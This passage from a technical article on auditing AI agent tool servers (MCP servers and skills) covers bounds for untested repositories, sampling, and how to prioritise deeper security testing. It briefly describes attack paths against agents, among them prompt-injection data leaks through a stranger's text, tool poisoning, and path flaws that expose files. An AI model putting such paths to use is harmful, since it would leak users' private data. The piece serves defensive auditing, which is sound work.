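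*k*/*N* ≤ share that would test positive ≤ (*k* + *N* − *m*)/*N*.

For SandScope, *N* is 100, *m* is 33 and *k* is 12. The share therefore lies between 12/100 and (12 + 67)/100, or 12% and 79%. This range rules out the possibility that fewer than one in ten of these repositories would test positive, but it doesn't show whether most of them would.

The gap between the limits always equals the untested share, here 67 percentage points. If Tan and colleagues had started with 1,000 repositories and tested 330, the gap would have been just as wide. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result in a simulated experiment with missing answers, where making the sample 100 times larger did not narrow the gap but raising the response rate did.

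Reading the source code can sometimes narrow the range without a test. SandScope recovered no tools from 29 of the 67 untested repositories. If an auditor read those 29 and confirmed that they contained no tools, the auditor could count them as negative, and the upper limit would fall from 79% to 50%.

### Flaws that the test misses

The bounds above describe how many repositories would test positive, which may differ from how many have the flaw. Twenty-one of the 33 tested repositories produced no witness, but some of them may still leak data through a call that SandScope didn't make, so the upper limit on the number with the flaw should include all 21.

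Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, worked out bounds for this situation early in the pandemic, when few people had been tested and the tests missed some infections. In the notation used here, let *u* be the largest believable share of negative results that are wrong. The upper limit becomes

(*k* + *u*(*m* − *k*) + *N* − *m*)/*N*.

If at most one in ten of SandScope's 21 negative results are wrong, the upper limit is (12 + 2.1 + 67)/100, or 81%. If at most four in ten are wrong, it is 87%. With no credible limit on *u*, it is 100%.

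SandScope's recall of 0.889 on prepared test programs suggests only one or two misses among the 33. The miss rate is probably higher in real repositories, because a leak there may occur only after a login or several steps.

Manski and Molinari kept their lower limit by assuming that every positive result was correct. That assumption is reasonable for witnesses, since anyone can check the matched text, but not for vulnerabilities, because some witnesses only echoed the test's own input. The data therefore don't rule out a vulnerability rate below 12%.

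### Narrowing the range with assumptions

By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so worst-case bounds alone left the infection rate almost entirely uncertain. Manski and Molinari added the assumption that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was credible because people usually needed symptoms or close contact with a case to get a test. The resulting range for the infection rate was still wide, at 0.1% to 51.7%, partly because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results to be wrong.

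Auditors have no equally good reason to assume a direction, since positive repositories could plausibly be either more or less likely to run than negative ones. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) offers a more flexible method, which limits how strongly a person's true infection status can affect their odds of being tested. An auditor could assume, for example, that being positive at most doubles or halves a repository's odds of running.

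Among SandScope's tested repositories, the odds of a positive were 12 to 21. Under that assumption, the odds among the untested repositories must be between half and twice as high, which corresponds to rates of 22% and 53%. The table shows what this and other assumptions imply for all 100 repositories, ignoring missed flaws:

| Assumption about the 67 untested repositories | Share of all 100 that would test positive |
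|---|---|
| None | 12% to 79% |
| Being positive changes the odds of running by at most a factor of three | 23% to 54% |
| Being positive changes the odds of running by at most a factor of two | 27% to 48% |
| They are no more likely to be positive than the tested ones | 12% to 36% |
| They are no less likely to be positive than the tested ones | 36% to 79% |
| They have the same rate as the tested ones | 36% |

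No published evidence shows which factor is right for agent repositories. The table is still useful because it shows how much a precise-looking estimate depends on the assumed factor. An auditor who publishes 36% for the whole collection is assuming the factor in the last row, even if the report doesn't state that assumption.

### Follow-up sampling

Better data can narrow the range without assumptions about the untested group. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed sending a cheap questionnaire to everyone in a survey, then interviewing in person a random sample of those who hadn't replied. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) describes how the US Census Bureau considered a modern version for its survey of businesses.

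In an audit, automated setup takes the place of the questionnaire, and skilled repair work takes the place of the interview:

1. *List every failure.* The list includes repositories that the tool could not resolve, as well as those that failed to build or start.
2. *Draw a random sample from the list.* The auditor does this before looking at how hard each repository would be to repair.
3. *Make the sampled repositories run.* This may take manual debugging, a test account or a local database.
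4. *Apply the original test.* The results then have the same meaning as the earlier ones.
5. *Combine the groups.* The rate in the sample stands for all the failures, and the repositories tested earlier keep their own results.

Suppose an auditor draws 15 of SandScope's 67 untested repositories, gets all 15 running, and finds that three test positive. This case is invented, since nobody has done such a follow-up. The sample rate is 20%, so the estimate for the whole collection is

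(12 + 67 × 0.2)/100 = 25.4%.

The 25.4% estimate is 11 points below the original 36.4%. The 12 known positives are a fixed count for these 100 repositories, so all the sampling error comes from the 15 repaired ones. For a random sample of 15 from the 67 failures, an exact 95% interval is 4 to 30 positives among all 67. That makes the overall share between 16% and 42%, compared with worst-case bounds of 12% and 79%. If the auditor had repaired 30 repositories and found six positives, the estimate would still be 25.4%, but the interval would narrow to between 19% and 34%.

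The random draw is essential. Thompson and colleagues note that analysts who chase every missing reply may concentrate on "quick wins", people they expect to resemble those who have already answered. Auditors would make the same mistake if they repaired the 15 easiest repositories, which probably resemble the ones that already ran and so provide little information about the rest.

Some repositories outside the sample may start working later, perhaps because a maintainer publishes a fix. They are like late replies to a survey. Thompson and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate leaves out late replies because the sampled cases already represent them. Survey managers dislike discarding data, so they include the late replies and accept a small bias. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by pinning every repository to a specific version when drawing up the list.

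The follow-up must also give the same result for a repository as the original round would have, an assumption that Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A repair that patches the code or installs older libraries could violate this assumption by adding or removing a flaw. Someone who has spent a day on one repository may also be tempted to try cleverer attacks than SandScope did. Those attacks are worth reporting, but the auditor should leave them out of this calculation because the other 33 repositories were never tested with them.

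### When some repairs fail

Follow-up rarely reaches everyone. In 2019, personal visits for the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey had a response rate of about 80%. Auditors may do worse, because they cannot restore a service that has shut down.

Replacing a failed repository with an easier one would bring the selection bias back. Coppock and colleagues instead apply worst-case bounds to the cases in the follow-up sample that are still missing. Suppose that 12 of the 15 sampled repositories run, three of them test positive, and three still fail. The rate in the sample is then between 3/15 and 6/15, or 20% and 40%. For the whole collection, the limits are

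(12 + 67 × 0.2)/100 = 25.4% and (12 + 67 × 0.4)/100 = 38.8%.

With only 12 new results, the auditor has narrowed the gap between the lower and upper limits from 67 points to 13. Accounting for sampling error widens the range to roughly 16% to 55%, which is still much narrower than the original 12% to 79%.

Coppock and colleagues also describe a sensitivity analysis for readers who find the worst case too extreme. It treats a chosen fraction of the missing cases as worst cases and gives the others the average of those observed in the follow-up. If the fraction is one half, the limits in this example become 27% and 34%, before accounting for sampling error. By trying several fractions, a reader can see how much the missing cases would have to differ from the observed ones before a conclusion changed.

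### Weighting by language or popularity

Weighting takes less work because it uses only the results already collected. If Go servers make up 11% of a collection but only 6% of those that ran, the auditor gives each tested Go server more weight so that the group counts for 11% of the estimate. This corrects the mix of languages, but it assumes that the missing data are what statisticians call ignorable, meaning that within each language the servers that ran have the same rate of flaws as those that didn't.

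Tan and colleagues did not publish witness counts by language, but they did separate dedicated MCP servers from looser projects:

| Group | Resolved | Tested in the deeper pass | Positive | Repositories represented by each tested one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated MCP servers | 42 | 26 | 9 (34.6%) | 1.6 |
| Looser projects | 49 | 7 | 3 (42.9%) | 7 |

Weighting each group by its number of resolved repositories gives (42 × 0.346 + 49 × 0.429)/91, or 39.1%. This is close to the unweighted 36.4%, but the agreement offers little reassurance because only seven projects represent all 49 in the looser group. One more positive among those seven would raise the estimate to 47%, and one fewer would lower it to 31%. The calculation also leaves out the nine repositories that SandScope could not resolve.

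Weighting can't help when a group has no results. Neither of SandScope's two Rust projects completed the scan, so an auditor would have to leave Rust out or merge it with another language and assume the two are alike. Even a large study can rely on a few servers. In the startup test by Huang and colleagues, 86.3% of Python servers started but only 11.9% of Rust servers did. With weighting, each Python server that started would represent about 1.2 servers, and each Rust server that started would represent more than eight.

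SandScope's sample contains only highly starred repositories, so weighting cannot extend its result to obscure ones. With a broader sample, an auditor could group repositories by stars or downloads and weight each group to match its share of all repositories. Weighting each repository by its number of downloads would instead estimate the risk in a typical download, rather than the share of repositories with a flaw, and one popular server could dominate the result.

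The assumption is most doubtful when the reason a repository failed is related to its risk. For example, among Python servers with similar numbers of stars, those that need a company's credentials may be the ones that fail, and weighting by language and popularity would not correct for this. A follow-up sample of repaired servers can test the assumption. If it holds, the repaired servers in each group should have about the same rate as those that ran the first time.

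### When a random sample has no positives

If a follow-up sample contains no positives, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate could still be well above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have never seen. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

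The rule of three, as statisticians call it, comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no positives:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Suppose an auditor randomly draws 60 repositories from 3,000 that failed to run, gets all 60 running, and finds no positives. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit is 3/60, or 5%, so as many as 150 of the 3,000 could still test positive. If the test detects only 80% of real flaws, the limit for real flaws is 3/(60 × 0.8), or about 6%. The rule doesn't apply to 60 repositories chosen because they were easy to repair.

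### Servers on the open internet

*Exposed by Design*, the July 2026 audit of MCP servers already on the internet, shows how selection bias can arise when the auditor doesn't control the installation. It confirmed 640 servers and fully tested 414. The other 226 rejected the test's requests, sent replies that didn't follow the protocol, or had gone offline. The paper warns that their security may differ from that of the tested servers and says "we cannot bound this selection bias".

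Worst-case bounds do limit it, because the number of untested servers is known:

| Finding | Servers flagged | Share of the 414 tested | Bounds for all 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OAuth (a standard way to control access) | 380 | 91.8% | 59% to 95% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% | 7% to 43% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% | 6% to 41% |

Even in the best case, 59% of servers lacked OAuth, so the claim that most lacked it holds. The command injection figure is much less certain, because the rate among tested servers could be too high by at most about 3 percentage points but too low by as much as 32. The paper's statement is correct only in the narrower sense that the data provide no basis for tighter limits.

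These bounds concern what the scanner would flag, and many of its signals were indirect. Manual review confirmed 68 vulnerabilities in total.

The selection also probably inflated one result, the 91.8% share of servers without OAuth. The audit tested only servers that a stranger could use without authentication, which excluded any server that enforced OAuth on every request. The true share may not be much lower, because some of the excluded servers may have used a simple access key instead of OAuth.

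For command injection, the upper limit depends on whether a positive means any server with the defective code or only one that a stranger can exploit. A server that requires a login may contain the same defect, but a stranger can't exploit it without getting past the login. Under the second definition, such servers count as negative and the upper limit falls. The paper doesn't report how many of the 226 failed for each reason, so a reader can't calculate the new limit. Auditors should publish these counts.

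The collection also changed quickly. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. The 640 servers are those seen at some point during four scans over nine days, and no single scan found more than 464. Bounds on the 640 therefore don't describe the servers online on any particular date.

Servers rated as critical risks were more likely to stay online. Only 9 of the 41 critical servers (22%) disappeared, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Servers that stay online longer are more likely to be found and to be available when testing starts, so the tested group may overstate the share of critical servers among all those ever deployed. An attacker who scans on a single day would also find mostly long-lived servers, so the same figures could be a fair guide to what that attacker would see.

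Follow-up sampling is harder with live servers than with repositories. An auditor can return to a saved copy of the code months later, but a live server may be gone within days, so the auditor has to draw and test the sample quickly. The auditor also can't repair a stranger's server or bypass its login without the owner's permission.

The bounds apply only to the 640 confirmed servers. If all of them belonged to a population of 21,000, roughly the Censys estimate, the bounds for command injection would range from 0.2% to 98%.

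## Choosing which repositories to test more deeply

Random follow-up samples are good for estimating how common a flaw is, but they are a slow way to find the most dangerous cases because most of the sampled projects will have few users. An auditor who wants to prevent harm has to choose how to divide a fixed number of hours among repairing repositories that don't run, testing working ones further, and having experts read the code.

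### A priority score

These uses can share one scale if the auditor estimates four quantities for each repository:

priority = (*r* × *f* × *h*) / *c*

Here *r* is the chance of getting the repository to run, *f* is the chance of a confirmed finding if it runs, *h* is the harm the flaw could do, and *c* is the expected number of hours of work. The result is the expected harm uncovered per hour.

Three hypothetical MCP servers illustrate the choice. Server A provides weather data and already runs. Server B handles customer email and fails at startup. Server C manages cloud accounts and needs a login that the auditor may never get.

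| Server | Chance of running | Chance of a finding if it runs | Harm | Hours | Priority | Priority without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 10 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 20 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

B comes first, although it is broken and the repair has only an even chance of working. If the auditor leaves out harm, A moves to the top with five times B's score. Forty hours of testing would produce an average of four findings with a total harm of 4 on servers like A, and 0.75 findings with a total harm of 7.5 on servers like B. A team that reports its success as a number of findings will therefore prefer easy repositories with minor flaws.

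The inputs are guesses, so it helps to check how wrong they can be before the ranking changes. B drops to a tie with A if its harm is 5.3 instead of 10, or if its chance of running is 27% instead of 50%. C would need twice its assumed harm to match A.

The time estimate should allow for stopping early. B's expected eight hours could consist of six hours of repair and a 50% chance of four hours of testing, which follow only if the repair works (6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8). An auditor can lower the expected time further by setting a limit on repair time.

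Having an expert read the source code first can avoid wasted repairs, and the same calculation can include this step. Suppose two hours with B's code would show whether a dangerous route exists. The auditor would then attempt the eight-hour job only in the 30% of cases where one does. The expected time falls to 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 hours, and the priority rises from 0.19 to 0.34. Even if the reviewer missed a quarter of the real routes and raised a false alarm on a fifth of the servers without one, the priority would be 0.23, still above 0.19. Server A doesn't need this step because testing it takes only an hour.

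### Estimating the four quantities

Auditors can fairly easily estimate the chance of getting a repository to run from records of earlier repairs, grouped by type of project and cause of failure. For example, dedicated MCP servers completed SandScope's scan nearly five times as often as looser projects, and a repository that is missing a library is more likely to be fixed than one that needs a company account. Auditors can also use these records to estimate how many hours a repair will take, if the records include failed attempts.

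Harm depends on what the tool can reach and how many people use it. Auditors often rate it by the worst possible outcome, but this can put nearly everything at the top of the scale. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 187 confirmed memory errors from a search of more than 4,000 C and C++ projects. Rated by worst case, 160 of the errors (86%) were high or critical. Those projects were not agents, but the same would happen with agent tools if every tool that reads files were scored as if it had leaked a master key. A coarse scale of 1, 10 and 100, with a written example for each level, would distinguish the tools better.

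The chance of a finding is the least known of the four. Nearly all the evidence comes from repositories that ran, but the estimate matters most for those that didn't. Asking a language model for a probability doesn't solve the problem. De Wachter and colleagues mention an evaluation in which a model's average stated probability was 0.35, when the true rate was 0.005. Inflating every estimate by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking, but a model may exaggerate more for one programming language or type of tool than another, so an auditor should use its estimates only to rank similar candidates.

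### Why common signals cannot rank

Because the chance of a finding is so uncertain, auditors rely on visible signals, such as a tool's capabilities or a project's popularity. How useful a signal can be depends on how many repositories have it. Lift is the rate of findings among the marked repositories divided by the rate among all of them. The marked group can't contain more than all of the findings, so

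lift ≤ 1 / share marked.

A signal that flags four out of five repositories can raise the hit rate by at most a quarter, even if it flags every flawed repository.

The table below uses shares from three studies. Tan and colleagues labelled the tools in their SandScope study by capability. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure for Python packages. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for eight classes of weakness.

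| Signal | Share marked | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensitive capability label (MCP tools) | 78.6% | 1.3 |
| Score of 0 for recent maintenance (Python packages) | 75.9% | 1.3 |
| Advertised details changed without notice (MCP servers with several versions) | 40.6% | 2.5 |
| Shell or process label (MCP tools) | 5.5% | 18 |
| Deprecated SSE connection (MCP servers) | 2.1% | 47 |

These are upper limits, and real signals fall well short of them. One example is SSE, an older way of reaching a server over the web. Kraishan's scanner raised a high-severity flag on 136 of the 308 servers that declared SSE (44%), compared with 11% of all servers, which is a lift of four. Part of that lift may come from what the scanner checks, since its most common high-severity flag was for servers open to the network without authentication. Even so, those 308 servers are a practical place to start.

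### Capabilities, traced paths and mismatches

Some combinations of capabilities indicate risk better than a single capability label does. The GitHub leak that Invariant Labs described required text from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send that data out. An auditor can look for servers whose tools provide all three. A server that reads incoming email, searches a customer database and posts messages would rank above one that only searches the database.

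No one seems to have published a test of how well this combination predicts confirmed findings. An auditor who applies it loosely could also flag too many servers. One tool with network access may both fetch a stranger's text and send data out, and 44% of the tools in the SandScope study had the network label, so the auditor should check whether each connection brings data in, sends it out, or does both. Servers with only two of the three still matter, because users may install another server that supplies the missing one.

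A traced path from a tool's input to a dangerous operation is more specific than a label, but its value depends on the type of flaw. Kraishan checked 42 of the scanner's findings in each of seven classes by hand:

| Type of finding | Judged real | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 93% | 425 |
| Caller's access token passed to another service | 79% | 98 |
| Network access without authentication | 71% | 1,373 |
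| Outbound request to an unchecked address | 71% | 191 |
| Unsafe handling of secrets | 38% | 99 |
| Overly broad permissions | 24% | 127 |
| Command injection | 17% | 152 |

At these rates, about 77 of the 98 servers flagged for token passing have a real problem, compared with only about 25 of the 152 flagged for command injection. Token passing therefore yields more real findings, even though command injection sounds more urgent. An auditor could weight each flag by the measured precision of its class before ranking the repositories. The scanner did poorly on command injection because it matched text patterns and didn't follow data through the program. Kraishan recommends confirming the data flow for such classes before a person reviews the findings. Even the findings judged real rest on one person's reading of the code, and nobody ran the servers.

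Mismatches between descriptions and code are less common than capability labels, so they are more useful for ranking repositories. DCIChecker, for example, flagged only about a tenth of tools. An auditor looking for leaks should start with undeclared uploads and changes, along with missing safeguards, and leave harmless exaggerations for later.

Changes between versions may also help auditors choose, and they can be detected from registry records without opening any code. In Kraishan's data, servers that kept their name but changed their description or web address had about three times the odds of a high-severity flag. Kraishan suggests that both the changes and the flags may reflect careless development. A smaller group of 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Most such moves are probably routine, but a hostile takeover would look the same from outside.

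### Popularity, exposure and maintenance

GitHub stars are the easiest signal to collect but one of the worst predictors of flaws. In Kraishan's census, star counts had almost no correlation with the number of findings. High-severity flags were most common in the second-lowest tenth of servers by stars (18.6%) and least common in the top tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend in between. Servers with more stars did have lower odds of a flag after adjustment for code size, age and other features, but all the visible features together explained little of the variation.

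Code size had the strongest association, but it could raise or lower a repository's priority. More code gives a scanner more chances to raise a flag, which increases *f*, and takes an auditor longer to test, which increases *c*.

People can also buy stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2026, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) used a tool called StarScout to search GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within short periods, as a seller's accounts would when filling orders. It found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns.

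Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived phishing or malware repositories, and AI projects were among the main recipients of the rest. One malware repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. The median MCP server in Kraishan's census had one star, so a batch of 50 would lift a server far above the median. If auditors treated stars as a sign of safety, an attacker could buy stars to have a repository tested later. StarScout identifies only suspected fakes, and some of the accounts it flags may belong to real people.

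Popularity still matters because a flaw in a widely used tool affects more people, but auditors need better measures of use than stars. De Wachter and colleagues first chose projects by stars and got many dead and hobby projects, because stars accumulate over a project's lifetime. They switched to a score based on how many software distributions included a project, how many other packages depended on it, and how often people installed it. The top-scoring projects had already been heavily tested, so the last rounds of the search used widely distributed projects that were mostly outside OSS-Fuzz, a large public testing service. For agent repositories, auditors could use downloads and dependent projects to measure use, and earlier audits to identify what has already been tested.

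Skills have no dependency records, because developers usually copy them from one repository to another. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated history of skill files on GitHub to reconstruct who copied from whom, covering about 2.2 million adoptions. Seddik then used a model to rank repositories with only data from before 1 April 2026, and checked the ranking against later adoptions. Auditing the 100 highest-ranked repositories would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most-starred repositories.

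The calculation assumes that an audit removes every flagged skill and all later copies of it. The flags also mark risky capabilities, such as bundled programs, and many of these skills may be harmless. The ranking predicts how widely a skill will spread, so it belongs in the harm term. It also gives a reason to act early, because only about a fifth of copies picked up later edits to their source, so a fix there leaves most existing copies unchanged.

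Exposure also affects the harm score. The same flaw deserves a higher score in a server open to the internet without a login than in one that runs only on its owner's laptop, because an attacker has more opportunities to exploit it.

Recent maintenance has been a weak signal. Scorecard's Maintained check counts commits and certain issue activity over the past 90 days. A project that averages one a week, or about 13 in total, gets the full score of 10. According to Tsakpinis and colleagues, archived projects and those less than 90 days old get 0. A two-month-old agent updated daily therefore scores the same as an abandoned one. Hegewald and Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, found that 63.5% of 3,248 research repositories scored 0 and 21.0% scored 10, so the check mostly sorts projects into two groups.

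Recent activity does little to help choose which MCP servers to test more deeply. Half of the repositories in Kraishan's census had received an update within about 16 days of the snapshot, and servers updated in the past 180 days had nearly the same odds of a high-severity flag as the rest. Maintenance status is more useful for deciding what to do after finding a flaw, because an abandoned project may have nobody to fix it.

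### How MCP-FSD chooses what to test

The four filters in MCP-FSD show how a working system combines several signals. Huang and colleagues used them to pick out the candidates most likely to return the contents of a forbidden file. The `git_add` flaw in the Git server passed through them like this:

1. *Is the flaw linked to a tool?* MCP-FSD gives priority to candidates in code that an MCP tool can reach, and to operations that handle file contents over those that only write files or run commands. The missing path check is in the code behind `git_add`, so it qualifies.
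2. *Can the caller supply a path?* MCP-FSD looks for inputs that appear to hold file paths, including entries in a list. The `files` input qualifies.
3. *Could file contents come back?* A tool that returns only a line count can't reveal a planted password. By itself, `git_add` returns only a confirmation, so the flaw passes this filter only in combination with `git_diff_staged`.
4. *Can the server run locally?* MCP-FSD keeps only servers that it can launch and test over stdio. The Git server meets this condition.

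The filters take little work to apply because they don't require tracing all the data in a program. In the priority score, the first three raise the chance of a finding with this particular test, but they don't reflect how many people use the server or how sensitive its data is. The fourth treats the chance of running as either 1 or 0.

The third filter can also undervalue a tool that causes harm indirectly. The Git server once had a `git_init` tool that could turn any writable folder into a repository, including the one that holds a user's login keys. A filter that looked only at each tool's own reply would have ranked `git_init` low because it returned no file contents, but the server's other tools could then stage and display the keys. MCP-FSD's static analysis flagged this flaw, and Huang and colleagues documented it from the code without the full three-case test.

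### The blind spot

Under the fourth filter, server B in the invented example would score zero instead of ranking first. The filter makes sense for a study that has to run each attack, but the resulting list is not a reliable guide to the most dangerous servers.

A local-only filter may exclude some servers that have more problems than those it keeps. Among the servers Kraishan scanned, 9.3% of those with no remote address had a high-severity flag, compared with 12.3% of those using the current web connection and 44% of those using SSE. Flags for overly broad permissions or passing on a caller's token were also more common in remotely hosted servers (2.1%) than in locally installed ones (1.25%). These are static flags, and some of the remote servers could probably also run locally, but the figures don't suggest that the filter removes mainly safe servers.

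The blind spot can grow over time. Suppose an auditor uses last year's confirmed findings to decide where to look this year. Hosted servers had no confirmed findings because nobody tested them, so they get a low estimate and go untested again. Each year, the data will appear to justify skipping them.

To avoid this, an auditor can rank candidates before considering whether they run, and reserve a fixed part of the budget for the highest-ranked of those that don't run. The auditor would spend this money on repairs if the candidate is a broken local server. If it is a hosted service, the auditor may spend the money on having an expert read the public code, or on the time needed to get the operator's permission and a test account.

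### Checking whether the ranking works

A ranking may look successful just because the auditor concentrated on the items it placed highest. De Wachter and colleagues measured this problem in their own work, where they used a small language model to order suspicious functions for review. In 51 lists that each contained at least one confirmed finding, the model's order put 24 findings in the top ten places, 7.5 times the 3.2 expected from a random order. But reviewers had read those lists from the top, so they were more likely to find flaws there.

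They then tried the same method on 75 publicly known flaws in projects where they had found nothing themselves. The model placed 16 of the 75 in the top 25 of their project's list, about 1.4 times the 11.1 expected at random. The ranking helped, but far less than the first result suggested.

Auditors can get a fair comparison by reserving part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for repositories picked at random. They should draw these from the whole collection, including repositories that don't run, and give them the same tests and time limits as the others. Those that don't run can also serve as the follow-up sample for estimating the overall rate.

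The basic measure is confirmed findings per hour, including hours spent on failed repairs. Counting unconfirmed issues can inflate the yield. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), an email from the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a week that an outside security engineer spent on curl's code, which produced 22 issues. At the time, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, so counting all the issues would make the yield 22 times higher. A second measure should weight each finding by harm, or the comparison will favor servers like A.

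A small audit can't settle whether ranking repositories leads to more findings than choosing them at random. Suppose 80 hours on ranked repositories produce 12 confirmed findings and 20 hours on random ones produce one. The ranked repositories yield three times as many findings per hour, but if the ranking were useless and the findings independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of a split at least this favourable to the ranking. With four times as many hours and findings in the same proportions (48 and 4), the chance falls to about 1%. Findings in one repository often share a cause, so it is safer to count each cause once.

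The ranking should also beat simple alternatives. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) tests a priority signal on 108 known flaws. When each method selected the same number of functions, the signal did better than choosing at random, choosing the most complex functions, or choosing the code with the most scanner alerts. The advantage was mostly in projects of 100 to 1,000 files and disappeared in small ones, where a reviewer could already read most of the code. An auditor of small MCP servers might therefore gain more from choosing which servers to review than from ranking the functions inside them.

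Later advisories provide another test that takes little work. The auditor saves the ranking on a cut-off date, waits, and counts the newly disclosed flaws in the repositories near the top. Seddik did this with skill adoptions, and the advantage over stars held when the cut-off date moved a month in either direction. The ranking must use only information from before the cut-off, and the count should leave out advisories that came from the auditor's own reports. Otherwise the test has the same bias as the 51 lists.

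Advisories also depend on where people look for flaws and who publishes them. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) compares repositories according to whether any of their advisories originated on GitHub. Those with such advisories tended to be better maintained, and 69% had a security policy, compared with 40% of the others. A test based on these advisories would favour a ranking that places well-run projects higher. A neglected server with serious flaws may never have an advisory, and the test would then count ranking it highly as a mistake.

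### The cost to maintainers

The expected cost should include the time other people spend reading the results. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000, not including any fixes.

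When an auditor sends unconfirmed findings to a project, its maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check them. The technology chief of OpenSSF estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a report can take two to eight hours. The project behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that it received just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, and 43 led to a published vulnerability. If the two-to-eight-hour estimate applies there, the other 360 or so took between 700 and 2,900 hours. The project also said that proving a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming one that can.

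Better AI models have changed the problem without removing it. Curl ended its cash rewards for reports early in 2026 because so many were worthless. By May, the reports were much better, but more than one was arriving each day (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). A later AI scan of curl produced 45 findings, of which the project confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Following the advice in one of the other four would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

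Duplicate reports add to the load because many people run the same tools. Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Google stopped accepting new submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026 after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. A Linux Foundation survey covered by Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that the problem was worst at large projects. Ranking repositories by number of users sends even more reports to these projects.

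Checking findings before reporting them usually saves time overall. Suppose a scanner produces ten candidates in one server, only one is real, and each report takes the maintainer four hours. Sending all ten takes 40 hours of the maintainer's time. If the auditor checks each candidate in an hour and sends only the real one, the total is 14 hours, four of them the maintainer's. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

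Huang and colleagues also submitted their 13 reports selectively, giving priority to cases where an attacker could bypass an existing check or where the code allowed more access than the project had publicly promised. A maintainer could fix these in the server without waiting for a change to MCP itself.

If a repository won't run, the auditor may have only a candidate vulnerability to report. It can still be worth reporting if the code provides strong evidence for it and the possible harm is serious. The auditor should send the report through a private channel, name the exact version and lines, and state that nobody has reproduced the attack. If ten tools share one faulty function, the maintainer needs only one report, preferably with a proposed fix.

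Some problems can be addressed without running the code. When Kraishan's scan found credentials that appeared to be live, they were reported to the hosting platform and to the services that had issued them. Those services could cancel the credentials even if the server never ran and its maintainer never replied.
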